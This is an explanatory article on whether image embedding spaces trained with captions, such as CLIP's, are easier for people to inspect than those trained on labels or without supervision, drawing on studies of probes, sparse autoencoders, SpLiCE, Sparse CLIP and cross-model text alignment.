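# Are embedding spaces trained on language easier for people to inspect than those learned without labels?

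## What an embedding space is and what it means to inspect one

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model uses to represent an input, such as a photograph, a sentence, a cell or a robot's movement. The list has a fixed length for a given model, usually several hundred or a few thousand numbers, so each embedding is a point (a vector) in a space with that many dimensions. Training arranges this embedding space so that inputs that resemble each other in some respect are close together. People use embedding spaces to search photo collections, sort cells into types and give robots a compact summary of what a camera records.

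Some embedding spaces come from training on written descriptions, and others come from the data alone. The best known of the first kind belongs to CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. Whether spaces of this kind are easier for people to inspect depends a good deal on what "easier" means and on how the spaces are trained.

Engineers usually measure nearness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide the sum by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

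Rotating the whole plane by a quarter turn changes the embeddings to (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), but their similarity is still 0.96. CLIP's training depends on the embeddings only through their similarities, so a rotated copy of its space would do exactly as well as the original. Training therefore doesn't tie a meaning to any position in the list, which is the main reason the 212th number in an embedding does not stand for "dog" or "outdoors". Another possible reason is that networks represent more properties than they have numbers, so each number serves several properties at once. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well people can interpret vision models, starts from this hypothesis. If it is right, a single number might rise for both brickwork and dogs' faces. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space that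 a model uses to represent some property of its input. A direction generally involves many of the numbers.

### Three kinds of training

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) presents the main kinds of training as versions of one task, which is to learn a good representation of the data. They differ in how much side information comes with the data. A language-supervised model is trained on images with written descriptions, a label-supervised model on images with classes from a fixed list, and a self-supervised model on images alone.

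CLIP is language-supervised. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text that had appeared alongside it. They first trained a model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly because many different texts can accompany a picture. They then switched to the easier task of picking out which text in a batch belongs to each image. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, a text encoder turns each caption into a vector of the same length, and training adjusts both networks so that true pairs have a high cosine similarity and all other pairings a low one. This is called contrastive training. A batch of N pairs contains N right pairings and N² − N wrong ones, so each of CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs contained more than a billion wrong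 pairings.

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the quantity that this training minimises, the loss. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of the i-th image and $y_i$ that of its caption, both scaled to length 1, and let $\tau$ be a positive number called the temperature. Then

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

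The first logarithm contains the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for an image, out of all the captions in the batch, and the second contains the probability of the right image for a caption. The loss is symmetric because it covers both directions.

Suppose a batch contains two photographs, one captioned "a dog on a beach" and the other "a red bus". Each image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other one, and the temperature is 0.05. Dividing the similarities by the temperature gives scores, called logits, of 6 for the right caption and 2 for the wrong one. Since e⁶ is about 403.4 and e² about 7.4, the right caption gets a probability of 403.4/410.8, or about 0.982. The negative logarithm of that is about 0.018. All four terms in the sum are equal in this example, so 0.018 is also the loss for the batch. If both captions had the same similarity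 to each image, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.693.

The temperature controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the probability assigned to each caption. If an image in a full batch of 32,768 pairs had a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of the 32,767 others, the right caption would get a probability below 0.2% at a temperature of 0.05. At 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, it would get more than 99.9%. CLIP's training started with a temperature of 0.07 and adjusted it along with the model's other parameters.

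The absolute level of the similarities does not affect this loss. If all four similarities in the example fall by 0.2, the logits become 2 and −2, which are still 4 apart, and the loss stays at 0.018. So a picture and its caption need not be close, as long as the alternatives are further away. In practice they are not very close. When Colin and colleagues used CLIP to compare people's descriptions of features with pictures of those features, the similarities ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, while mismatched pairs averaged 0.19. They attributed this narrow, low range to the modality gap, a separation between the regions where image embeddings and text embeddings lie. *BiCLIP* (2026) also reports this gap for SigLIP.

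Zhai and colleagues proposed a variant called SigLIP, which decides separately whether each text belongs to each image instead of comparing captions with one another. The batch of two therefore yields four independent yes-or-no decisions. Images and texts again end up in a shared space.

In self-supervised training, the signal comes from the images themselves. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains by matching different views of one picture. By default, according to *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), DINO cuts two large crops, covering at least 32% of the picture, and eight small ones. A "teacher" network receives only the large crops, while a "student" network of the same design receives all of them. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another.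 The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

This scheme can fail because two networks that gave the same output for every image would match perfectly. CLIP avoids this by pushing mismatched pairs apart. DINO instead centres the teacher's outputs, which stops any one from dominating, and sharpens them, which stops them from becoming uniform. A later version, DINOv2, also trains the student to match the teacher's output for patches of the image that are hidden from the student. Neither version uses text in training, and no person specifies which similarities between images should count.

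Image models trained without labels no longer lag behind those trained on language. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network with nearly 7 billion parameters on a collection that included 1.689 billion curated web images. Each of its embeddings has 4,096 numbers. The network performs about as well as the descendants of CLIP on tasks that concern the whole image, and better on tasks that need detail at particular places in the image.

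Label-supervised training is the oldest of the three. The standard example uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training images that people sorted into 1,000 classes, and training raises the score of the right class for each image. Caron and colleagues object that this often reduces everything in a picture to one concept from a preset list. This training uses very little language. Radford and colleagues point out that most classification datasets mark each image with a numeric code and keep the class names in a separate file, so replacing the names with nonsense syllables would not change the training. But people chose the categories, and the resulting space has to keep them apart.

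Newer models combine these training methods. *SigLIP 2* (2025) uses SigLIP's loss together with caption writing, and adds DINO-style matching and masking tasks in the last fifth of training.

### From a phrase to a query

After training, CLIP's text encoder accepts any phrase, including phrases that never occurred as captions. Buchanan and colleagues describe how to use this for image search. The image encoder first embeds every image in a collection, and the embeddings are stored. When somebody types "a dog asleep on a sofa", the text encoder embeds the phrase, and the system lists the images by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the phrase's, from highest to lowest. The stored embeddings don't change, so a new query needs only one pass through the text encoder and a round of multiplications.

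The same step produces classifiers. A person writes one phrase per class, the text encoder embeds the phrases, and each image is assigned to the class whose phrase lies nearest. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as generating the weights of a linear classifier from a description. Their best model classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples, which matched the original ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on all of them.

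However, accuracy depends on how the classes are worded. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. In a set of pet photographs, a "boxer" is a dog, but the text encoder could just as easily place the word with athletes. Putting the class name into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5.

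A plain DINO model has no text encoder, so a user who wants to search its space has to start from an example image and look for its neighbours. A label-supervised model accepts only the words on its list of labels. CLIP turns a phrase into a direction in the space, and a search ranks images by how closely they align with that direction. The search uses the whole vector at once, so the user can search without understanding any part of the embedding.

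### Probes and sparse autoencoders

To find out what an embedding contains, researchers often fit a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on embeddings while the model that produced them stays frozen. To test whether embeddings record the presence of an animal, for example, a researcher collects images labelled "yes" or "no", fits one weight to each number in the embedding so that the weighted sum separates the two groups, and then checks the result on new images. High accuracy means that the embeddings contain the information and that a flat boundary through the space is enough to extract it. But a probe tests only for what its designer chose to look for, and a high score doesn't show how the space is organised. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images and got nearly equal scores from probes for the ImageNet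 classes, 65.8% and 66.4%. Yet the two models' embeddings differed sharply in which images were similar, with CLIP's similarities following the type of object and any writing in the image, and DINO's following colour and style more closely.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of things to look for. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time:

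$$z \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m$$

Here $z$ is the embedding, each $d$ is a feature (a direction), and each $a$ is the strength of that feature, with nearly all of the strengths at zero. For most of their models, Colin and colleagues expressed each embedding of 768 numbers as a combination of at most 38 features, drawn from 7,680. They applied the method to the separate embeddings that a vision model produces for small square patches of an image, so one can also map where in the image a feature responds. A single number in an embedding often stands for several things, and limiting the number of active features is meant to make each feature stand for only one. Even a feature that does so has no name, so a person has to look at the images that activate it most strongly and work out what they have in common.

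### What "easier to inspect" can mean

The claim that one embedding space is easier to inspect than another covers at least three different abilities.

One way to inspect an embedding space is to search it by description. A user types some words, and the search succeeds if the right images, cells or movements appear at the top of the list. Even then, the user may learn nothing about how the model arranged them.

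Another is naming a feature correctly. A faithful name must describe what the feature represents. Suppose the nine images that most activate a feature all show fire engines. "Fire engine" fits all nine and is a plausible name, but it is wrong if the feature also responds to red barns and red coats.

The last is predicting where or when a feature will respond. With a new photograph, the test is whether a person can point to the part that will activate the feature. With a robot's movement, it would be whether they can pick out the moment that will. Colin and colleagues measured this ability separately from naming. In some trials people clicked on a new image, and in others they wrote a description.

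A space can do well on one of these and badly on another. CLIP's space can return excellent results for typed queries even if nobody can say what its individual features are, because a query doesn't use them one at a time. A DINO space might have features that people recognise immediately but no way to search by typing. Even for a single feature, people may be able to predict where it responds without being able to name it, or the reverse. Somebody might learn from examples to point to a feature that responds along the lower edge of rounded objects but have no word for it, while "dusk" is easy to say but hard to point to. Across the six models that Colin and colleagues tested, though, scores for naming and predicting mostly rose and fell together.

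There are three positions on what captions contribute. The first is that training on captions makes the space itself readable because it "connects that representation to language," as Radford and colleagues put it, while the representation is still forming. The second is that text only adds a way to query the space in words, which engineers can build onto any finished space, as Siméoni and colleagues did when they aligned DINOv3 with text after its main training. The third is that captions hide what they don't mention, so a space trained on them may be easy to query in words and, for that reason, misleading about everything the captions left out.

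## The case that training on captions makes the space itself readable

The case for captions cannot rest on CLIP's individual coordinates. They are as arbitrary as DINO's, because rotating all the image and text embeddings together leaves every similarity unchanged.

Training on captions places phrases in the same space as images, so anyone can compare any phrase with any image. Rotating the space doesn't change these comparisons, because the phrases rotate with the images. To find out what lies in a region of DINO's space, a person has to look at images from it, but in CLIP's space they can also check which phrases have vectors pointing in that direction.

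Independently trained models differ arbitrarily in their coordinates, but the angles between their embeddings of images and phrases are much the same. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's CLIP models with three models trained independently of them: a CLIP trained on the public LAION collection, SigLIP, and FLAVA, another model of images and text. They subtracted each model's average embedding, then found the rotation, with reflections allowed, that best aligned one model's embeddings of pet photographs with the other's. This raised the cosine similarity between two models' embeddings of the same photograph from near zero to about 0.8 to 0.9. The same rotation also aligned the text embeddings, although it had been fitted only to images.

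Gupta and colleagues also derive what such an angle measures. For an image x with embedding u and a text y with embedding v, a model that minimised the contrastive loss perfectly would satisfy

$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + C$$

where τ is the temperature, C is a constant, and the fraction compares how often the image and the text occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose one phrase accompanies a certain kind of picture twenty times as often as chance predicts, and another exactly as often as chance predicts. At a temperature of 0.01, their similarities to the picture differ by 0.01 × ln 20, or about 0.03. Real models only approximate this, because a cosine can't exceed 1 and an embedding has a limited number of dimensions. Still, it gives the landmarks a definite meaning: a picture lies close to the phrases that people write beside such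 pictures unusually often.

*Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the image embeddings are fixed and only the text embeddings learn. In this model, training turns the vector for a general concept, such as "animal", towards the average of all the images that the concept covers, measured from the centre of the space. Someone using that vector as a reference point for inspecting the space would want it to be there. But because the model takes the arrangement of the images as given, it can explain how text embeddings come to fit that arrangement, but not whether captions helped to produce it.

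### Rewriting an image as a short list of words

The original axes mean nothing, so anyone who wants readable axes has to choose new ones. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) describes a way to choose them from the image embeddings alone, using text only afterwards to label them. The method takes the directions along which the embeddings vary most and applies Varimax, a rotation that makes each image score high on a few directions and near zero on the others. In two illustrations, one hand-picked and one random, the top images for a rotated direction had more in common than those for an unrotated one.

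In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) rewrite an image embedding as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings, so that it can be read as a list of words with a weight beside each.

The method begins with a fixed vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues took the most common words and two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs, and pruned them until no two had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They kept 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases. The vocabulary doesn't depend on any particular task, and nobody has to label images for it.

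No sum of text vectors with positive weights can bridge the modality gap, so SpLiCE next subtracts the average image embedding from each image and the average vocabulary vector from each phrase, then rescales the results to length 1. To check that this removed nothing important, Bhalla and colleagues ran the method on the average image embedding itself. The method returned "flickr", "posed", "pics" and similar words, which describe photographs in general.

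SpLiCE then looks for the weights. Let a be the centred image embedding, D a matrix with the vocabulary vectors as its columns, and c the list of weights, none of them negative. The method solves

$$\min_{c\,\ge\,0}\ \lVert a - Dc\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the image and the weighted sum of phrases. The second is λ times the sum of the weights, a penalty that drives most weights to zero. Bhalla and colleagues write the penalty as 2λ, so λ here is twice theirs. They rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" doesn't describe anything.

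Suppose the vectors for "dog", "beach" and "frisbee" are at right angles to one another, a photograph's embedding measured along them is a = (0.8, 0.59, 0.1), and λ is 0.2. Because the vectors are at right angles, each weight can be found separately. The weight for "dog" minimises (0.8 − c₁)² + 0.2c₁, whose derivative, −2(0.8 − c₁) + 0.2, is zero when c₁ is 0.7. Every weight is the coordinate minus half of λ, or zero if that would be negative, so c = (0.7, 0.49, 0). These weights describe the photograph as mostly dog and somewhat less beach. "Frisbee" drops out because its coordinate is no larger than half of λ. The weighted sum of the three vectors still points almost the same way as the original embedding, with a cosine similarity of 0.995.

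The answer is much less reliable when the vocabulary contains near-synonyms. If "puppy" had exactly the same vector as "dog", any division of the 0.7 between the two words would fit equally well. If instead the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and differ along a fourth dimension, in which the photograph's coordinate is 0, the solution is still 0.7 for "dog" and nothing for "puppy". But a second photograph, identical except for a coordinate of 0.11 in the fourth dimension, gets 0.71 for "puppy" and nothing for "dog". The two photographs' embeddings have a similarity of 0.994, but their lists begin with different words.

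Pruning makes this less severe. If "puppy" has a similarity of only 0.9 to "dog", the second photograph gets 0.52 for "dog" and 0.20 for "puppy". But 15,000 phrases in 512 dimensions still overlap a good deal, so a word's absence from the list is weak evidence that the embedding lacks the concept.

These lists keep most of CLIP's accuracy at classifying images. Bhalla and colleagues generally recommend about 10 to 30 words per image. With 20 to 35, the rebuilt embeddings classified 66% of the images in a set of scenes correctly, against 67% for the original CLIP embeddings. Accuracy fell further on two sets of object photographs, from 90% to 86% and from 92% to 83%. When they allowed 512 words, the same as the number of values in the embedding, accuracy on ImageNet matched CLIP's 55.2%, but a list that long is not readable.

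The lists also make some tasks easier than they would be with a plain embedding. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in photographs of celebrities. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. In CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled images, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", and no such words appeared near the top for "man". A manual check found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. In a user study, people rated the word lists as more relevant to the image and more informative than those from two other methods. However, that study compared methods of explanation and did not test whether caption-trained models are easier to explain than others.

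The rebuilt embeddings are often no closer to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from random directions, which doesn't fit this case well. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is "noise" without semantic content, since accuracy stays high without it. But that is accuracy at naming objects, a test that words are bound to do well on. A part that records layout or texture would also look like noise on this test.

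A phrase's position in the space sometimes poorly reflects its meaning. Adding "not" to a vocabulary word produces a vector with an average similarity of 0.87 to the original, or 0.61 after centring. This is higher than the similarity between photographs and their own captions. Reading the direction of "not dog" as the absence of dogs would therefore be badly misleading.

### Why concepts might add up

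SpLiCE assumes that an image's embedding is roughly a sum of vectors for the things in the picture. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and comparing the combined image's embedding with weighted sums of the two pictures' separate embeddings. On ImageNet, the best-fitting weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average. That weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the combined image's embedding, so addition gives a fair approximation with a sizeable error.

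There is a theoretical reason to expect something like this. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) treat a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" as a linear probe whose weights come from the text encoder. The same probe has to work for a cat on a sofa, in the snow or in a spacesuit, although training pictures cover only a tiny share of the possible combinations. They ask what properties the image embeddings must have for this to work.

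Suppose a cat indoors has the embedding (1, 1) and a dog indoors has (−1, 1). A probe trained on these two uses only the first number and classifies positive values as "cat". If moving outdoors always adds (0, −2), the cat outdoors is at (1, −1) and the dog at (−1, −1), and the probe classifies both correctly although it was trained on no outdoor pictures. If moving outdoors adds (−1.5, −2) instead, the cat lands at (−0.5, −1), and the probe classifies it as a dog. For the setting not to affect the probe, the shift for the setting has to be at right angles to the shift for the animal.

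Uselis and colleagues prove a general version for concepts that each have two values. They require the probes to get every combination right and to give the same predicted probabilities when retrained on any other adequate set of examples. The usual training procedure converges towards the flat boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Under these conditions, the score for one concept can't depend on any of the others, so changing a concept always adds the same vector, and the vectors for different concepts are orthogonal (at right angles). Conversely, embeddings with this structure allow probes to generalise in the required way.

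Reading such a space would require few vectors. Ten concepts with five values each have almost 9.8 million combinations, but 50 vectors, one for each value, would be enough to describe them all. The argument seems to favour training on captions, because a caption usually mentions only part of a picture. In effect, CLIP's training applies probes derived from text to millions of scenes in which everything the text doesn't mention varies. This should push the image encoder towards separate, additive directions for the things people mention.

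The embeddings of existing models can partly be described as sums of concept vectors. Uselis and colleagues tested this on three sets of images that vary systematically in properties such as shape, colour and position. The sums explained 0.4 to 0.6 of the variation in the relevant part of the embeddings, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models that fitted the additive pattern better were also better at recognising new combinations of concepts.

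However, the DINO models fit the pattern about as well as CLIP and SigLIP. The proof also holds for probes trained on labelled examples, because they impose the same conditions as probes made from text. Orderly directions are therefore not unique to caption training. CLIP also provides a ready supply of phrases whose embeddings point roughly along those directions.

### One feature for photographs and cartoons

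A better argument for captions would be that they change which features a model learns. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on activations from CLIP and from DINOv2. Each autoencoder had 24,576 features, and the activations were for patches of ImageNet photographs, recorded at the eleventh of twelve layers. That layer comes before the space that CLIP's images share with text, so any difference there would be in how the image network itself works.

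One CLIP feature responded to car crashes, crashed planes, cartoon drawings of collisions and damaged metal in general. Stevens and colleagues call it a feature for "accident". The closest DINOv2 feature they found responded to only some of the same pictures, and its strongest ImageNet examples had nothing to do with crashes. DINOv2 split the pictures among several features based on appearance, such as one for crumpled metal.

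Stevens and colleagues found a similar contrast for countries. A CLIP feature for Brazil responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The nearest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. A flag and a pavement don't look alike, but text that mentions Brazil connects them, and the researchers suggest that this is how CLIP came to group such things together.

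This is the most direct evidence that captions make features easier to name, but it is thin. Stevens and colleagues found their examples by looking through features by hand, and they also chose the autoencoders' sparsity and learning rate by inspecting the resulting features. A handful of features out of 24,576 can't show how common such abstraction is in CLIP. They also searched only from striking CLIP features to their nearest matches in DINOv2. A search that started from striking DINOv2 features might have found some with no good match in CLIP. The two models were also trained on different collections of images, which might explain the contrast. Liu and colleagues could rule out that explanation in their controlled training of CLIP and DINO.

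Many of DINOv2's features are also easy to recognise. Stevens and colleagues show features for sand, paintings, toilets and beds. When they suppressed the sand feature, a classifier that had labelled patches of a beach as "sand" labelled them "earth, ground" or "water" instead, and its labels for the rest of the picture hardly changed. People can understand a feature like this even though DINOv2 was trained without captions. If training on captions does make features easier to recognise, it probably helps more with abstract or cultural groupings than with ordinary objects and materials.

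CLIP's space as a whole also records style in a form that is easy to extract, even if some features, such as the accident feature, respond in the same way to a photograph and a cartoon. *Substance or Style* (2023) reports experiments with probes that detect alterations to an image, such as redrawing it in another artistic style. After training on a few styles, probes on the embeddings of CLIP and of ALIGN, a similar model, could detect new ones. They generalised better than probes on models trained only on images.

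Stevens and colleagues had to name their features by looking at pictures. Text can do part of this work in CLIP, as Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) show in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* for attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer. They used the TextSpan algorithm, which records a head's output for many images and picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation. It then removes that direction and searches again, so that each new description covers something different. Working from five hand-labelled examples, ChatGPT then labelled each head by what its descriptions had in common, such as "colours" or "locations".

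Madasu and colleagues checked by hand how many heads in six CLIP models had at least three descriptions that matched their label. The share ranged from 14.5% to 56.2% across the models, and the best result came from one of the two largest. All six had learned from captions, so training on captions doesn't guarantee heads that are easy to label. The method needs a text encoder, so there is no comparable figure for a model like DINO.

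### Building sparsity into the training

SpLiCE and sparse autoencoders both look for readable directions after training. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) tried to make CLIP's own coordinates readable from the start. They made the final embedding 72 times wider, going from 768 numbers to 55,296, and passed it through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They kept the ordinary contrastive loss.

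The ReLU rules out most rotations of the embeddings because it never outputs negative numbers. For example, rotating the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and a ReLU could never output the second. A coordinate can therefore acquire a meaning of its own.

The ReLU also encourages sparsity. When no number is negative, two embeddings have a similarity of zero only if no coordinate is positive in both. Contrastive training pushes mismatched pairs apart, which the model does by using different coordinates for different content. In small trials, widening the embedding without a ReLU left every coordinate active, and a ReLU without the widening reduced accuracy. Forcing sparsity with a penalty, or by keeping only the 512 largest numbers, gave lower accuracy than the ReLU. Qin and colleagues suspect those methods restrict the model too early, whereas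 the ReLU lets sparsity develop gradually.

They then trained two full-size versions on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, each with a different temperature limit, and compared both with an ordinary CLIP of the same design.

| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP | Sparser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Mean accuracy on six image sets, without labelled examples | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
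| Accuracy on ImageNet alone | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Right image ranked first for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Right caption ranked first for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Sparsity barely lowers classification scores, but it lowers scores for matching images with full captions by a few percentage points, and by more in the sparser version. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while the captions in this test usually mention several things. The model with more readable coordinates may therefore be somewhat worse at search by description.

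Most coordinates in the sparse models respond to both images and text, so a simple way to name them is to find the words that activate them. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 English words through the text encoder and recorded which ones activated each coordinate most. These top words usually matched the top pictures. One coordinate responded to photographs, logos and written forms of "dog", and another to David Beckham. A third responded to British money, buildings and food, but its top words were mostly names of cities, so someone who saw only the words might have thought it represented places. Agreement between top words and top pictures can't establish whether names found this way are faithful.

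Because the coordinates are readable throughout training, Qin and colleagues could also follow how concepts form. After 1% of training, most coordinates already responded to both images and words, but their meanings kept changing. The coordinate that ended up representing Beckham first responded to goatees and later to the actor Ryan Gosling. Another first responded to red fruits and assorted animals, then narrowed to rose hips and ended up representing the dog rose.

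They tested the names by connecting the sparser model to a language model that describes pictures. Changing the coordinates that responded most to a word changed the description accordingly, for example from a dog to a cat. Changing only one or two coordinates worked best. When they changed many coordinates strongly, the language model often produced abnormally long and confused answers.

Qin and colleagues compared their model with sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary CLIP using a measure called Clarity, the average cosine similarity between all the images that activate a feature. On ImageNet the sparser model scored 0.559, two existing autoencoders scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the baseline for the dataset was 0.485. But the similarities came from OpenAI's CLIP, so a group of images counts as clear if CLIP places them close together, whether or not a person can tell what they share. Scores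 of this general kind deserve some suspicion, since Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that standard interpretability measures for vision autoencoders mostly failed to agree with one another or with a score they had checked in a small user study.

Sparse CLIP makes a good case that a model can have readable coordinates and still perform well, but a weaker case that captions make them readable. Qin and colleagues point out that earlier autoencoders trained on ordinary CLIP's shared space found mostly features that responded only to images or only to text, even though that model had also learned from captions. The ReLU and the wider embedding made the difference. The theory behind them links non-negative contrastive training to a method for splitting data into additive parts, and it applies to contrastive training in general.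 A model trained on images alone could use the same two changes to get sparse coordinates, but it would have no text encoder to suggest names for them.

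## The case that text only adds a way in, which any space can be given later

People can use Sparse CLIP's text encoder to find candidate names for its coordinates because training matched that encoder to images. On the second view, this matching can be done after the image model is trained. A model trained on images alone may already separate dogs from cats and beaches from kitchens, so it lacks only a translation between its embeddings and words. Engineers can add one without changing the model. AION-Search, a tool for searching galaxy images, adds text to a frozen encoder in this way.

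This view holds only if typed queries work on spaces trained without captions, and work because of those spaces rather than the translation. The second condition is harder to establish.

### Borrowing CLIP's text encoder

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, showed that a single linear layer can provide a useful translation. They took vision models trained only on ImageNet, some with labels and some (including DINO) without, and passed the same photographs through each model and through CLIP. They then looked for the matrix W and the vector b that best predict CLIP's image embedding from the other model's:

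$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert Wf(x_i)+b-c(x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the vision model's embedding of the i-th image and $c(x_i)$ is CLIP's. The map is affine, meaning it multiplies by a matrix and then adds a fixed shift. Fitting it requires images but no captions or class labels. In tests with another vision model as the target, about a fifth of ImageNet's training images was enough.

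The mapped embeddings lie in the space that CLIP's images share with its text, so a user can type a phrase and rank the images by their similarity to it. Let t be the phrase's text vector, scaled to length 1. Then

$$t\cdot\big(Wf(x)+b\big)=(W^{\top}t)\cdot f(x)+t\cdot b$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the original embedding, with weights $W^{\top}t$ and offset $t\cdot b$. Once the map exists, any typed phrase can become a probe without labelled examples for that phrase. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the mapped embedding, but for a given image that length is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't affect which phrase fits best.

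These probes work surprisingly well on models trained without captions. Moayeri and colleagues used networks with about 25 million parameters and a training set roughly 0.3% the size of CLIP's. The self-supervised vision transformers, which were trained without class labels, reached 85% accuracy on a task with 17 groups of animals, such as salamanders, turtles and lizards. On a few tasks, a mapped model outperformed the CLIP model whose text encoder supplied the vectors.

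Most of the models also beat CLIP at naming colours, but that test used eleven plain swatches, one per colour, so each swatch was worth nine percentage points.

Most models did little better than guessing on handwritten and photographed digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models did not learn to distinguish digits because doing so is of little use for understanding ImageNet. But they also fitted the map on ImageNet photographs, so the map may have dropped information that the embeddings contain. Researchers could test these explanations by training a probe on labelled digits. Without such a probe, a failed text query is weak evidence that a space lacks the information.

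How the map is fitted affects what people can find through it. In a variant, Moayeri and colleagues trained the map to classify ImageNet photographs directly, with the text vectors of the class names as targets. With the same vision models, average accuracy rose by about 5% on tasks related to ImageNet and fell by about 11% on unrelated ones. This training required the map to preserve only the information needed to match photographs to class names.

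The same map can turn an existing vision model into a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores an image on named concepts and decides from those scores alone. Moayeri and colleagues did this with a label-supervised ResNet-50, using 28 attributes to sort images into ten classes. Their classifier was 93.8% accurate, against 94.5% for one given human attribute labels. On individual attributes, an image that had the attribute outscored one that lacked it only about 80% of the time, and the scores for colours were the least reliable. The classifier's accuracy is weak evidence that the names fit, because 28 scores can separate ten classes even when some of their names fit badly.

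A readable bottleneck can still expose mistakes. In one example, the classifier called a truck a ship. The photograph contained a lot of sky, and the concept that most favoured "ship" over "truck" was "blue".

Moayeri and colleagues also translated in the other direction. They mapped the vectors that three classifiers use for the ImageNet classes into CLIP's space, then had a captioning system based on the language model GPT-2 produce one word for each. Crowd workers judged the word relevant to pictures of the class in 95% of cases for ResNet-50 and 92% for a DINO transformer. Relevance is a lenient standard, because "bird" would presumably pass for any species of bird.

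### Explaining a single decision

A description of the whole image often fails to explain why a classifier gave a particular answer. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier labels "cat". Text-to-Concept describes the photograph with the word "cushions", which is accurate but irrelevant to the classifier's decision.

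Their own method, TEXTER, adds several steps before the translation. It finds the six internal units that contributed most to the prediction and generates an artificial image that activates them strongly. It then maps this image's embedding into CLIP's space and compares it with 130 candidate descriptions written by two other models. For the cat, the result is "whisker spots".

With a DINO transformer, this worked only after a sparse autoencoder had split the embedding into features. The classifier gave the artificial image the original label in 89% of cases when the method used the autoencoder's features, but in only 8% when it used the raw units. Access to words wasn't enough, because the researchers first had to find suitable parts of DINO's space to describe.

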